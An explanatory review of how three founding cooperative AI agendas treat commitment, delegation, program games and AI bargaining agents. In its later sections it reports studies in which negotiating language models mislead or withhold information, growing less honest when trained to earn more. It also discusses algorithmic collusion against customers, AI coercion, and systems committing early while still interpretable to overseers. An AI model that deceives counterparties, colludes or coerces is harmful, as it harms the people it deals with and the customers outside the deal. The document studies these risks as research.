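# Commitment and Delegation in the Founding Research Agendas of Cooperative AI

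## What a commitment is and why the three agendas care about it

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, a commitment is a promise or threat that a party has bound itself to carry out. A buyer can make a commitment by paying a deposit, and a general can make one by burning the boats his army would need to retreat. If a party cannot bind itself in a way that others have reason to believe, agreements that would benefit everyone can fail. Game theorists call this a commitment problem.

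Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and the people who use them can reach and keep such agreements. Commitment matters here partly because software differs from people in that a programmer can open a program to inspection or permanently delete an option from it. Three documents from 2019 to 2023 set much of the early agenda.

### The three documents

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Jesse Clifton wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published it in January 2020. The Effective Altruism Foundation had posted parts of it on the forum LessWrong in December 2019. Clifton is concerned with destructive conflict, coercion (getting something from another party by threats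 or force) and lasting situations in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. He covers commitment in a section on "credibility" and returns to it in the parts on governance, bargaining and human behaviour.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues from Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for AI researchers at large. They thought the field had spent too much effort on contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They divide what cooperation requires into four capabilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions that support the other three. In one of their examples of commitment, a driver may be willing to let another car in, but only if that car will continue across the lanes instead of staying in front.

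Conitzer and Oesterheld, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that game theory needs new foundations to deal with AI agents, which may be copies of one another or able to read one another's code. They open with an example in which two nearly perfect AI agents fail together. Each agent supplies one part of a service and chooses that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent values the quality of the service, as humanity does, but also gets a bonus of 4 for supplying the weaker part, or 2 if the parts tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. Either agent can gain in the same way from any tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is a service of quality 0, which gives each agent 2.

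Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper has no section on commitment, but it relies on the concept when it discusses players who give up options before a game starts, charities that donate only if another charity does too, and programs that read each other's code before acting.

### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example of a commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld give it these payoffs, with Row's first in each pair:

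| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gains 1 by defecting whatever Column does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Both players know everything that matters, and talking beforehand would not help.

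Suppose Row promises to cooperate no matter what, and Column is quite certain that Row will keep the promise. Column can get 3 by cooperating or 4 by defecting, so Column defects. Row gets 0 instead of the 1 Row would have had without the promise, so an unconditional promise fails here even when the other side believes it.

A conditional commitment works. If Row binds itself to the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do", Column gets 3 by cooperating, because Row also cooperates, and 1 by defecting, because Row also defects. Column therefore cooperates out of self-interest, without needing a commitment device of its own. Dafoe and colleagues make the same argument with slightly different payoffs ranked in the same order.

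The rule works, however, only if Row can make its action depend on Column's, and Column knows about the rule in advance and believes it. If Row merely waited for Column to cooperate and then chose freely, it would choose a payoff of 4 over 3.

In other games, a simpler, unconditional commitment is enough. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets 0.5, and a crash gives both 0. If one driver is visibly unable to swerve, the other will swerve, because 0.5 is better than 0. This works only if the other driver has not made the same commitment.

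### When a threat is credible

Clifton uses "credibility" for the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Clifton's example is a threat with three moves. First, Threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, Target decides whether to give in. If Target refuses, Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

Clifton gives payoffs for a simplified version of the game. If Target gives in, Target loses 5 and Threatener gains 5. If Threatener carries out the threat, Target loses 10 and Threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0, and we assume they also get 0 if Threatener makes a threat and then drops it.

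Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. Once Target has refused, carrying out the threat would lower Threatener's payoff by 2 and could no longer change Target's mind, so Threatener doesn't carry it out. Target foresees this, compares 0 for refusing with −5 for giving in, and refuses. Threatener therefore gains nothing by threatening.

Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept, doesn't exclude such bluffs, because it requires only that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Threatener's strategy "threaten, and carry it out if refused" and Target's strategy "give in" form a Nash equilibrium, because Target prefers −5 to −10 and Threatener, who gets 5, never has to act on the threat. Game theorists exclude these bluffs by using subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies must also form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the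 game that could still follow, including parts that the players never reach. A one-shot threat of this kind is empty by that standard.

Commitment changes the outcome. If Threatener can convince Target that it can no longer drop the threat, Target faces −10 for refusing and gives in. With these numbers, any penalty above 2 for backing down is also enough. The same device that makes a promise credible in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes extortion succeed here, and all work on commitment carries this danger.

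Clifton names two other routes to credibility. A party that meets the same opponents repeatedly can become credible by doing what it said it would do. People also sometimes carry out threats even when doing so is costly to them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer, yet people typically refuse unfair ones. Clifton suggests that AI systems with humans in the decision process, or systems trained alongside other agents, might do the same. If so, subgame perfection would be a poor guide to which of their threats are empty.

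### Information problems and commitment problems

The case for singling out commitment rests largely on political scientists' work on war. War destroys things, so two states should both prefer some settlement to fighting. Clifton takes from James Fearon three explanations for why rational leaders might still fight. The states may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to the terms of a settlement, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

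Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem too. Clifton illustrates the point with a war simulator that both sides trust. Suppose a territory is worth 100, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 40 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker. If they let one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory, their expected values are 60 and 40, so both are better off. But the state that loses the simulation gets nothing, and it could still expect 40 from fighting if it is the stronger state or 20 if it is the weaker, so the simulation can replace the war only if both states can bind themselves to its result.

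Dafoe and colleagues, crediting Fearon and Powell, claim that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they have an information problem or a commitment problem. If this is right, AI tools that only help people understand one another and communicate will not fix failures caused by commitment problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This division depends heavily on the assumption that the parties are rational, however. Clifton warns that advanced AI systems, or humans working with them, may follow rules of thumb that a utility function describes poorly. Dafoe and colleagues also concede that the two causes are often entangled in practice, and that a remedy for one can substitute for a remedy for the other. The division seems more useful for asking what a proposal would fix than for classifying real conflicts.

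### Kinds of commitment, and what holds them in place

A commitment device is anything that makes a party keep a commitment. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish devices in three ways. A soft device changes the party's incentives, for instance by penalizing non-compliance, while a hard device removes options, as burning the boats removes the option of retreat. One party can operate a unilateral device alone, but a multilateral device requires the consent of several parties. The commitment itself may be unconditional or may depend on events or on what others do.

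Unilateral, unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, since a party often needs only to do something that is hard to reverse. For example, a large firm that adopts a technical standard can shift the expectations of a whole industry. Unilateral conditional commitments are more powerful, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows, but harder to build, because the party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitment devices in use are multilateral, as legal contracts are.

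Their example of how these categories can overlap is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an attempt to elect the US president by national popular vote without amending the Constitution. Each participating state promises to award all its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same. A state that did this alone might give its votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected, with no assurance that the national winner would take office. The condition removes that risk. Once enough states have joined, their separate conditional promises amount to one joint, unconditional commitment.

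The compact also shows that a conditional commitment can go a long time without taking effect. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia had joined by June 2026, according to the campaign's own website, National Popular Vote (2015). Together they held 222 of the 270 electoral votes needed to activate it. As of November, Democrats control enough states to supply the rest, according to PBS News' *Farewell to the electoral college* (2026).

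Besides commitments a party can make on its own, Dafoe and colleagues list four kinds of commitment device that depend on social infrastructure: reputation, a social planner (a trusted third party or central authority to which agents hand their decisions), contracts, and hardware that others can trust.

Reputation works as collateral because a party with a good name loses something valuable if it breaks its word, even to someone it will never meet again. The logic is that of repeated play, and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show when it holds. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, and each values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Both follow the grim trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ).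 Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if γ is at least 1/3. At γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so a player who cares that little about the future defects.

Reputation can support commitments among strangers only if they can learn how others have behaved. Online marketplaces such as eBay provide this information by letting users rate one another. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI research could help design better rating systems and verify agents' identities. Verification matters because an agent that can change its identity can abandon the reputation it put at stake.

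Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repetition alone is enough to sustain cooperation. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. They also cite simulations by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear of one another's defections. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation fell suddenly from all the players to none.

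### Disarmament in verified steps

For games played only once, Conitzer and Oesterheld turn to hard commitments made in advance. Although having more options does not usually hurt a player, giving one up can make sense if it induces the other side to give something up in return. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) formalised this idea. Two players take turns visibly and irreversibly removing actions from their own repertoires until one of them removes nothing. They then play the game that is left.

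In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, removing an action achieves nothing. If Row removes Defect, Row can only cooperate, and Column defects and gets 4. Row foresees this and keeps Defect. Deng and Conitzer add a third action, Painful, which is bad for both players, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. If one player chooses Painful and the other defects, each gets 0.5. If one chooses Painful and the other cooperates, the first gets 0 and the cooperator gets 0.1. If both choose Painful, both get 0.

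With all three actions available, both players still defect and get 1. Suppose Row then removes Defect. If Column keeps Defect and plays it, Row responds with Painful, which gives Row 0.5 instead of 0, and Column also gets only 0.5. Column therefore does better by removing Defect too. In the remaining game, Cooperate is each player's best action whatever the other does, and both get 3. Neither player uses Painful in the end, but it protects Row after Row has removed Defect and before Column does the same.

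Deng and Conitzer turn this into a general test. A player's security level is the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does. A sequence of steps can hold in equilibrium exactly when, at each step, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than the payoff they are promised at the end. After Row's first step, Column's security level is 4 in the ordinary game and 0.5 in the extended one. Column is promised 3, so this step meets the condition only in the extended game.

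Some desirable outcomes fail this test along every possible path. Deng and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a path exists is NP-complete, even with a limit of three rounds. This means that a proposed path can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. In their follow-up, *Disarmament Games with Resource*, players give up resources, and with them every strategy that needs those resources. That paper contains hardness results of the same kind, as does *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), on the related question of whether a game allows any disarmament that is sure to leave no player worse off.

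Players can do better if they can disarm gradually, by capping the probability with which they will choose an action. Deng and Conitzer proved that the players can then reach at least any feasible pair of payoffs above their security levels. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the players take turns lowering their caps on Defect. If they knew which step was last, whoever had to take it would refuse, and every earlier step would then unravel too. So after each step, a random draw decides whether disarmament ends. Each step must also be small enough that the other player doesn't prefer to stop and exploit the difference. If the chance of ending is one in ten, a player can cut the cap to about 37 per cent of its previous value, but no lower.

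A cap on a probability is hard to verify from outside because a single action reveals almost nothing about it. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the idea fits AI better than people, because two developers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain behaviour. This still assumes that each developer can check that the code they read is the code that runs.

### What AI changes

Clifton expects AI to alter strategic interaction through three abilities: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successor agents, and modelling other agents. The last two could help make commitments credible. An agent that can rewrite itself could delete its option to back down, or build a successor that lacks the option. This would be a kind of hard commitment device that people do not have. If AI systems are fairly transparent to one another, the other side could check that the option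 is gone.

There are also reasons to expect AI systems to have more trouble than humans making credible commitments. Humans evolved signals, such as visible anger, that help others recognize a serious threat, and AI systems lack these. Their inner workings may also be opaque, which could leave a sincere system with no way to show its sincerity. Clifton thinks the credibility of an agent's commitments probably depends on how interpretable the agent is, meaning how well others can understand its internal reasoning.

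Clifton asks how interpretability might develop and how that would affect the commitments AI systems make. One question is whether AI systems, if they are becoming harder for their overseers to interpret, will be inclined to commit early, while the overseers can still verify what the systems have done. Clifton also asks how interpretable agents will be if they learn by training alongside other agents, and whether a person can make a credible commitment on behalf of a system that learns by imitating that person.

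An agent may also be unwilling to commit. Clifton points out that an agent which suspects its model of the world is wrong may hesitate to bind itself to a plan based on that model. A commitment is valuable because it holds when the agent is tempted to abandon it, but in some of those cases abandoning it would have been right.

Clifton wants experiments on when humans believe an artificial agent's commitments, how they act once they do, and whether either changes as people become more familiar with such machines. The last question affects how much we can learn about later behaviour from experiments done now. As a precedent, Clifton cites Quek's laboratory war game, in which human players went to war much more often when they could not make enforceable commitments.

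## Handing the decision to a mediator, a program or an AI bargainer

A party that cannot bind itself may be able to hand its decision to somebody or something that can. All three agendas discuss this, but they cover different arrangements. Dafoe and colleagues describe several players handing their choices to one mediator, a trusted third party that acts for all of them. Clifton's agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's both study program games, in which each player submits a program and the programs read one another before acting. All three agendas also touch on what most people would now call delegation, where a person (the principal) lets an AI system bargain for them.

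Players need a different reason for trust in each case. With a mediator, they must trust the third party. In a program game, they must trust that the code they read is the code that runs. With an AI bargainer, they may have nothing to read, so they can judge it only by what it says and what it has done before.

### A shared mediator

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) works through an example of mediation, which Dafoe and colleagues do not. Each player names an action and says whether the mediator may act for them. The mediator calculates what each player would get from the named actions. It then picks the combination of actions that gives the delegating players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the named actions. It cannot change the action of a player who did not delegate,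 and it does nothing unless at least two players delegate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (McAleer and colleagues' numbers differ slightly), if both players name Defect and both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and the named actions would give each 1. If only one delegates, both still defect.

| | Column defects and keeps control | Column names Defect and delegates |
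|---|---|---|
| **Row defects and keeps control** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row names Defect and delegates** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A player who wants to cooperate should name Defect. If Row names Cooperate and Column names Defect, the named actions give Column 4. No other combination gives Column as much, so the mediator has to leave Row with 0. Naming Defect and delegating is never worse for Row than any other choice, and it is better if Column does the same. Neither player can exploit the other's cooperation, because the mediator cooperates only after both have delegated.

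McAleer and colleagues proved that in any two-player game, delegating an action is at least as good as taking it oneself. But delegating is not always strictly better. If Column keeps control, Row gets 1 whether or not Row delegates, so it is still an equilibrium for both players to keep control. With more than two players, keeping control can be the better choice.

Earlier designs gave players a stronger incentive to delegate by using those who did to punish those who didn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes no difference, since the punishment is to defect, but in larger games it can hurt everyone. In McAleer and colleagues' example, one customer of a restaurant-booking platform chooses for himself, and a punishing mediator sends all the other customers to the same restaurant to crowd him out. In their simulations with learning agents, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator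 in random games with two players and two actions each, but did worse as the number of players or actions grew.

A mediator also has to know what the players want. When McAleer and colleagues gave their mediator wrong information about the players' interests, the players stopped delegating, and results returned to roughly what they were without a mediator. This ability to opt out is an advantage over a central planner, whose mistakes players can't avoid. But players still have to trust the mediator to follow its own rule.

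### Smart contracts and trusted hardware

Dafoe and colleagues point to tools that could support contracts without a central authority. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. Trusted hardware is designed to let others check what it runs and to resist tampering by its owner. Dafoe and colleagues expect such tools to let people hand increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on events in the world. The tools can also make statements more believable. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could serve as evidence after an accident.

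In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could pay a deposit of 2 into a smart contract that keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. A player who defects then gains 1 but loses the deposit of 2, so both cooperate. However, the contract depends on somebody reporting who defected.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperative AI had too readily assumed that commitment devices work. Several of them worked at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, and they drew on problems with devices already in use.

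One problem is manipulation. On a blockchain, whoever orders the transactions can see other people's trades in advance and insert their own just before or after them, at those people's expense. An auctioneer can also cheat in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has seen both can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. A smart contract could run this auction exactly as written, and the winner would still overpay by 39. Users can cheat too, by giving the commitment device false information or by blocking other people's commitments so that their own comes first.

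Some methods for getting AI agents to cooperate require each agent to see the other's internal parameters, which a company may want to keep secret. The company could instead show them to a mediator who vouches for them, but a bribed mediator could vouch falsely, and no single agent could prove it.

Sun and colleagues' remaining concern is integrity, meaning whether a commitment will hold once the device is running. Cryptographic proofs can provide this assurance, but in 2023 they made even a small language model such as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower. Most deployed systems instead watch for violations and penalise them. That works badly when one violation can earn far more than the penalty takes away, and Sun and colleagues cite exploits of this kind that caused losses of $20 million.

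They still favour decentralised devices, and they recommend blockchains for testing how AI agents coordinate when real money is at stake. But their examples undermine the idea that removing the central authority removes the need for trust, since someone still orders the transactions and reports the facts.

### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld introduce program games with an example of two charitable funds. Each is giving away its last $10,000, so neither can count on a later favour in return. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 places the same value on a dollar spent cleaning the streets of Town 2.

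Assume that neither fund cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 30,000 + 20,000 = 50,000, and the other gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean their streets.

Now suppose that AI systems manage the funds and that their code is public, perhaps because donors demand transparency. Each program could try to predict what the other will do and choose the best response. If each starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Even a correct prediction wouldn't help, because cleaning the streets is the best response to anything the other fund might do.

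In a program game, people choose which programs to submit, and the programs then act for them. The simplest program that supports cooperation compares the other program's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. If both funds submit it, both give to the climate. A fund that submits anything else faces a program that defects, so it can get at most 30,000 instead of 40,000. Neither fund gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The program is a conditional commitment, but its condition is that the other program is identical rather than that the other player cooperates.

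This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs must match exactly. An extra space could break it. The funds' programs would probably differ much more, since each would contain code for its own causes, and they would then defect against each other even though both were written to cooperate.

Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Some cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. ϵGroundedFairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, is simpler. With a small probability ϵ, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

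Suppose ϵ is 1 per cent and both players submit this program. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 1 per cent chance that the program cooperates without running a simulation, so the chain is certain to end, after 100 runs on average. The last run always cooperates and each level above copies it, so both players get 3 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

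A player who submits a program that always defects does much worse. ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates with it 1 per cent of the time and defects the other 99 per cent, so the defector earns 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 instead of 3. In the charity example, the defecting fund gets 30,200 instead of 40,000. ϵGroundedFairBot loses little by occasionally being exploited, since it earns 0.99 against a defector instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting.

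Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that cooperates with probability q earns 1.03 + 1.97q, so it earns the most by always cooperating. It also can't cooperate only when it is being simulated, because it receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game. A smaller ϵ reduces what a defector can gain but takes more computation. At 0.1 per cent, a defector earns only 1.003, but two copies of ϵGroundedFairBot need a chain of 1,000 runs on average.

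### What program games leave out

Program games have many equilibria. One is a pair of programs that always defect, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up there. Players can also fail to cooperate when each chooses a program that supports full cooperation. If one player submits the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself and the other submits ϵGroundedFairBot, the first program defects because the other's code is different, and the second copies the defection 99 per cent of the time. The players' expected payoffs are then 1.03 and 0.99. To avoid this, somebody has to coordinate the choice of programs beforehand.

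The approach also relies on the designers to be rational. It explains which programs sensible people would submit, but not how an AI agent should reason when it meets another agent whose code it can read. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the designers' point of view may be appropriate, since people do design these systems. They would still like a learning agent that could discover something like ϵGroundedFairBot by itself.

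A trust game shows how hard it can be for an agent to decide what to do when it may be in a simulation. Player 1 can give player 2 $10, which is tripled to $30, and player 2 can then return any part of it. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 gives nothing. But suppose player 1 can simulate player 2 first. When player 2 finds that it has received $30, it may be in the simulation, where returning $15 would persuade player 1 to hand over real money, or in the real game, where it would do better to keep everything. What it should do depends on how likely it is to be a simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate this probability.

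Clifton notes that most of the research covers only two players and a single round. It is also unclear when agents would want to show each other their code, or how well they could cooperate if they could read only part of it. Clifton suggests studying the Treaty on Open Skies as a precedent for mutual inspection, since its members allowed flights over their territory to monitor their military activities.

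Even complete access to an agent's code may not make its commitment credible. Clifton imagines two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons at the same moment. Each has read the other's program and knows that it will output Cooperate. But unless something guarantees that the output controls the robot's arm, the robot may still press Defect. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" and suggests that it might be narrowed by physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographic proofs that Sun and colleagues discuss would close only part of the gap, because they can show which program produced an output but not what the machine then did with it.

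### AI systems that bargain for people

Clifton considers a future in which people control powerful AI delegates that gather resources for them and keep them safe. Their overseers might need a manual on how to bargain in a crisis and use surrogate goals, which divert threats towards things the principal does not value. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that different people may use copies of the same software agent. Such an agent might cooperate with its copy if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

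Whether a delegate can make commitments for its principal depends partly on what people believe about the delegate. Clifton suggests drawing on research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on machines. In laboratory games, people usually assume that their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do, but they may not assume this about a computer they consider highly intelligent. Clifton also asks how quickly people use a commitment device when given repeated chances, and how others react.

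Clifton's question about a person making commitments on behalf of a system that imitates them is harder. The other party can rely on the person's promise only if the system has learned to keep promises as that person would, including in situations where it never saw them act. The other party would need evidence about the system's training as well as the person's character.

Recent experiments provide more evidence about whether delegates serve their principals than about the issues discussed above. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip colour had a different value for each player, and players knew only their own values. Each group played three games, and the same language model offered a different kind of help in each. As an advisor it suggested moves, as a coach it commented on the player's own plan, and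 as a delegate it moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the delegate did 8.4 percentage points better, while the advisor and the coach made no clear difference. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, as the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for multiple comparisons. Players nonetheless preferred to stay in charge, as 44 per cent would choose the advisor for another game and 19 per cent the delegate. Zhu and colleagues think the advisor helped less because people changed or ignored its good suggestions. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn.

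This experiment could not test commitment. Zhu and colleagues hid from each player whether the others were using AI, so nobody could respond to another player's decision to delegate. Players could also take back control on the next turn, so delegating did not bind them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) handed over more control. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents running the company's language model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one that the employee it represented already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

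Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and for $38 when the weaker one did. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, averaging 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. If this holds in larger markets, principals could be badly served for a long time without finding out.

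An agent's instructions can affect the outcome, as can the choice of model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended on who had written the instructions. The three economists call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

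Project Deal's agents could bind their principals, but only because Anthropic had promised beforehand that the exchanges would take place. The participants were also colleagues, who had their own reasons not to back out. We can't tell from the experiment whether strangers would believe an agent's promise if its principal could profit by breaking it.

Strangers have reason to be wary of AI bargainers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries when one side knew both parties' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated the better-informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The averages for five models were between 1.01 and 1.26. Training the agents to earn more made them stronger negotiators but less honest. The agents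 could only talk and make offers, so the experiment shows that their word is unreliable when nothing backs it. It doesn't test what they would do if they could make binding commitments.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing delegation as commitment, although its 9,840 negotiations involved only AI agents. In bargaining over several rounds, the more patient side usually gets more. A company can instruct its agent to act more patient than the company is. The patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. But Liang and Xu told both agents what the settings were. In a real negotiation, a company would have to convince the other side that its agent had these instructions and that nobody would change them when the delay became expensive.

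## Threats, rival commitments and collusion

The conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma can also serve a cartel. If the players are two firms and cooperating means keeping prices high, the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" earns both firms more at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues list collusion among the dangers of their research, along with exclusion, or harm to people outside the cooperating group. Criminals, for example, use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to deal with strangers. Dafoe and colleagues also cite work in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms could make collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate.

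Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms too, in a footnote on settings where cooperation is unwelcome. They add that some approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems competing with one another. Research on when learning systems cooperate could therefore also help people who want to prevent cooperation.

### Coercion and punishment

Dafoe and colleagues are next concerned that cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands what others want can more easily find their weaknesses, and one that has learned to send believable messages can deceive. Commitments can also be used to coerce, as in the threat game.

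One question raised in the founding agendas is whether multilateral commitment devices, such as contracts, might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. There is good reason to think so, because few people would consent to being threatened. But the need for consent protects only the parties to the contract. A price-fixing agreement, for example, is multilateral but harms customers, who have not agreed to it.

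Coercion is also hard to remove because cooperation often depends on it. A contract works because a party that breaks it can be punished, and most people want the state to be able to use force against those who use it privately. Competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach agents to cooperate within a group. If so, training would tend to produce competitive and cooperative skills together.

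Clifton worries that research on credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective. The law does not usually let extortionists make a threat credible by arranging to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. Clifton asks how much worse off societies would be if anyone could make any commitment they liked, and also warns against applying idealised models of rationality naively, as some critics think strategists did during the Cold War.

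### The commitment race

Clifton's other addition is the commitment race, a term he takes from Daniel Kokotajlo. If a commitment to carry out a threat unless the other side yields improves one's bargaining position, each side wants to make it first. Clifton models this as a game of Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Column does not commit | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row does not commit** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
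| **Row commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

As before, a player who visibly commits first wins. The danger arises when neither player can see whether the other has committed. Suppose Column commits with probability p. Row then expects −p from holding back and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p from committing. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.1, so in the mixed equilibrium, where both players randomise, each commits one time in ten. On average, both commit in the same play once in 100 plays, and each player expects −0.1, whereas both would get 0 if neither were able to commit.

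DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes how two AI systems might make incompatible commitments. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash. But an AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

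Transparency can slow a race to commit first or speed it up. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device and respond before it is finished. But transparency also gives parties a reason to commit, since a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. Much probably depends on what the parties can see and when. Inspections that reveal preparations leave time to negotiate, but if parties can reliably see only finished commitments, each has a reason to finish first.

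### Careful commitments

Clifton proposes a more careful commitment in response to the race. Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 1 to each. Each commits to fight only if the other rejects a particular split, instead of threatening to fight unless the other gives up the whole prize. Both should prefer this if the split gives each more than they expect from the original game.

If the two parties expect to play the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each expects a payoff of −0.1, so an equal split is better for both. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 is also better for both, so they need some way to choose. Clifton suggests a bargaining solution, a formula that picks one division from all those the parties would accept. The Nash solution, for example, maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which in this symmetric case gives each party half.

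This mechanism works only if both parties use the same solution and nearly the same estimates. Suppose one calculates its share as 0.50 and the other, using slightly different figures, calculates 0.52. Their demands add up to 1.02, and both have committed to fight over the difference. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle for this reason and suggests committing to a procedure with several rounds of offers instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it split.

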